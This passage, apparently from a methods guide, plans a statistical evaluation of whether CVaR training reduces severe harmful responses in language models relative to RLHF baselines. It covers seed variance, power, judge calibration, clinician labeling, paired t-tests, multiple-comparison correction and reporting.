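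$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{1}{S}\Big(\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2+\frac{v}{n}\Big),$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2$ is the variance caused by training and $v/n$ the variance caused by sampling and labeling. More prompts per pair reduce only the second term.

Suppose RLHF produces 20 severe responses per 10,000 prompts and the CVaR method produces 10. With 30% variation between seeds, training adds a standard deviation of 6.7 responses to each pair's difference. Sampling and labeling add 7.5 under the procedure described below. Because variances add, the combined standard deviation is 10.1. Ten pairs then have about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

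Three pairs would have 18% power, and only 31% even with unlimited prompts and perfect labels. The 30% variation is an assumption that a pilot should check. If the variation were only 8%, close to that in the code-generation example, ten pairs would have about 95% power.

The tester should include every planned run, even one that collapsed during training, because dropping bad runs after seeing their results would make a method look more reliable than it is. Because the ten pairs share one reward model, the tester can't tell from them whether the result would hold with a newly trained one.

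### Scoring and auditing by hand

An automated judge that played no part in training or checkpoint selection scores all the responses. The tester sets the judge's threshold low enough to catch about 95% of severe responses, which means it also flags about 5% of the others. Clinicians then rate responses by two-stage labeling, without knowing which model wrote each one. A second clinician checks every serious or severe rating and 5% of the rest.

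| Resource | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training | 10 CVaR runs and 10 RLHF runs |
| Final prompts | 100,000 |
| Final responses | 300,000 (CVaR model and two baselines) |
| Ratings of flagged responses | about 15,500 |
| Ratings of unflagged responses | 15,000 (5,000 per model version) |
| Second ratings | about 3,500 |
| Clinicians' time at two minutes per rating | about 1,100 hours |

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two checks that can reveal a faulty procedure before the tester runs the full test. The tester can run both on the tuning prompts. A null test compares two sets of responses from the same model, so any consistent difference must come from the procedure. A positive control includes cases with a known effect. Here the tester could mix in 100 responses that experts have already judged severe. If the judge flags 95 of them,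 its sensitivity is probably between 89% and 98%.

The tester should also read the severe responses, because a total can hide a single mistake repeated many times. If most of the severe responses involve the same drug, sampling new responses to related prompts would show how common the problem is.

### Analyzing the ten pairs

The analysis starts by subtracting the CVaR model's estimated severe-harm rate from the RLHF model's in each pair. A paired t-test on the ten differences then accounts for variation from seeds, sampling and labeling together. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that common methods for grouped data can give 8–12% false positives instead of 5% with only 11 to 20 groups. The t-test avoids this by using a wider interval when there are few pairs, although it assumes the differences are roughly normal.

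Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose generalized linear mixed models, which estimate several sources of variation at once. These would be a useful second analysis, but they could be unstable with so few severe responses, so this design uses the simpler test.

Suppose the average difference is 10 severe responses per 10,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of 10.1 across pairs. The 95% interval is 2.8 to 17.2, or a reduction of about 14% to 86% from the baseline's 20. This supports a claim that the CVaR method reduces severe harm, but not a claim that the method halves it.

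If the average difference were 2, the interval would run from −5.2 to 9.2. The tester could then reject a claim that severe harm fell by half but could not rule out a 40% reduction.

The main conclusion requires a significant improvement over both baselines. Each comparison can use the ordinary 5% level, because a false conclusion would require both comparisons to be significant. This requirement lowers the power. If each comparison has 80% power, the test as a whole has between 60% and 80%.

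| Result | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| Less severe harm than both baselines, with refusals within the limit | CVaR training reduced severe harm on this kind of prompt, beyond what a better mean or greater distance would explain |
| Less than the distance-matched baseline only | A general improvement in scores may explain the gain |
| Less than the mean-matched baseline only | Risk-neutral training that moves equally far may work as well |
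| Less than both, but with too many refusals | The CVaR model causes less severe harm, possibly because it answers fewer questions |
| No clear difference from either baseline | The claim lacks support, but the interval shows which reductions remain possible |
| More severe harm than either baseline | The claim is false for that comparison |

### Several metrics and tail levels

With 12 independent metrics and no real difference, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 46%. Results at several tail levels overlap, so the chance is lower for them but still above 5%.

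This plan tests the secondary metrics only if the primary result is significant, and then applies Holm's correction. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Suppose the p-values are 0.004 for CVaR at 1%, 0.015 for CVaR at 5%, 0.03 for CVaR at 10% and 0.20 for the rate of serious or severe harm. The limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first two results are significant.

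The *evalci* software applies this correction to every comparison a tester runs, including those left out of the final paper. It also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. This method is reasonable for exploring many categories of harm, but the tester should confirm any discoveries on new prompts.

### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the main result and see which alternative explanations the test covered. The reporting checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes stating what variation the error bars cover and avoiding bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. Intervals for the difference between two models can still include negative values.

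| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Claim | Type of tail, $\alpha$, severity scale, primary metric and registration date |
| Prompts | Source, number, selection rules and separation from tuning data |
| Generation | System prompt, temperature and responses per prompt |
| Training | Every seed, failed runs, total computing time and settings tried |
| Controls | Mean score, KL distance, refusals and helpfulness for each model |
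| Scoring | Judge version, share flagged, human labels in each group and agreement between raters |
| Main result | Severe responses per run, average difference and 95% interval |
| Other results | Every metric and tail level tested, with corrected p-values |
| Records | Full responses, judge outputs and human ratings, with restricted access where necessary |

### A version for a small academic budget

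A university group could train eight pairs of small models and compare them on 10,000 difficult prompts, 1,250 for each pair. It could use the combined rate of serious and severe harm as the primary metric and the mean-matched baseline as the only baseline. If that baseline gives seriously or severely harmful answers to 5% of the prompts, the test needs 20,000 responses and about 2,700 human ratings, which take 90 hours.

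With the same judge accuracy and 30% variation between seeds, this design has about an 85% chance of detecting a halving of the rate. Five pairs with 2,000 prompts each would require the same number of responses but have only about a 60% chance. When seeds vary this much and the budget is small, adding training runs helps more than adding prompts per run.

A positive result would support the claim that CVaR training reduced serious harm in small models on difficult prompts. It would not support several broader claims:

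- **Harm in ordinary use.** The test uses only difficult prompts.
- **Severe harm.** Most failures might be serious rather than severe, and the severe ones could become more common while the combined rate fell.
- **The worst 1%.** Each model has only 12 or 13 responses in that tail, too few for a precise CVaR.
- **An advantage over longer RLHF training.** Without the distance-matched baseline, the group can't tell whether risk-neutral training that moved equally far would do as well.
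- **Larger models.** Both the effect of CVaR training and the variation between seeds could change with size.
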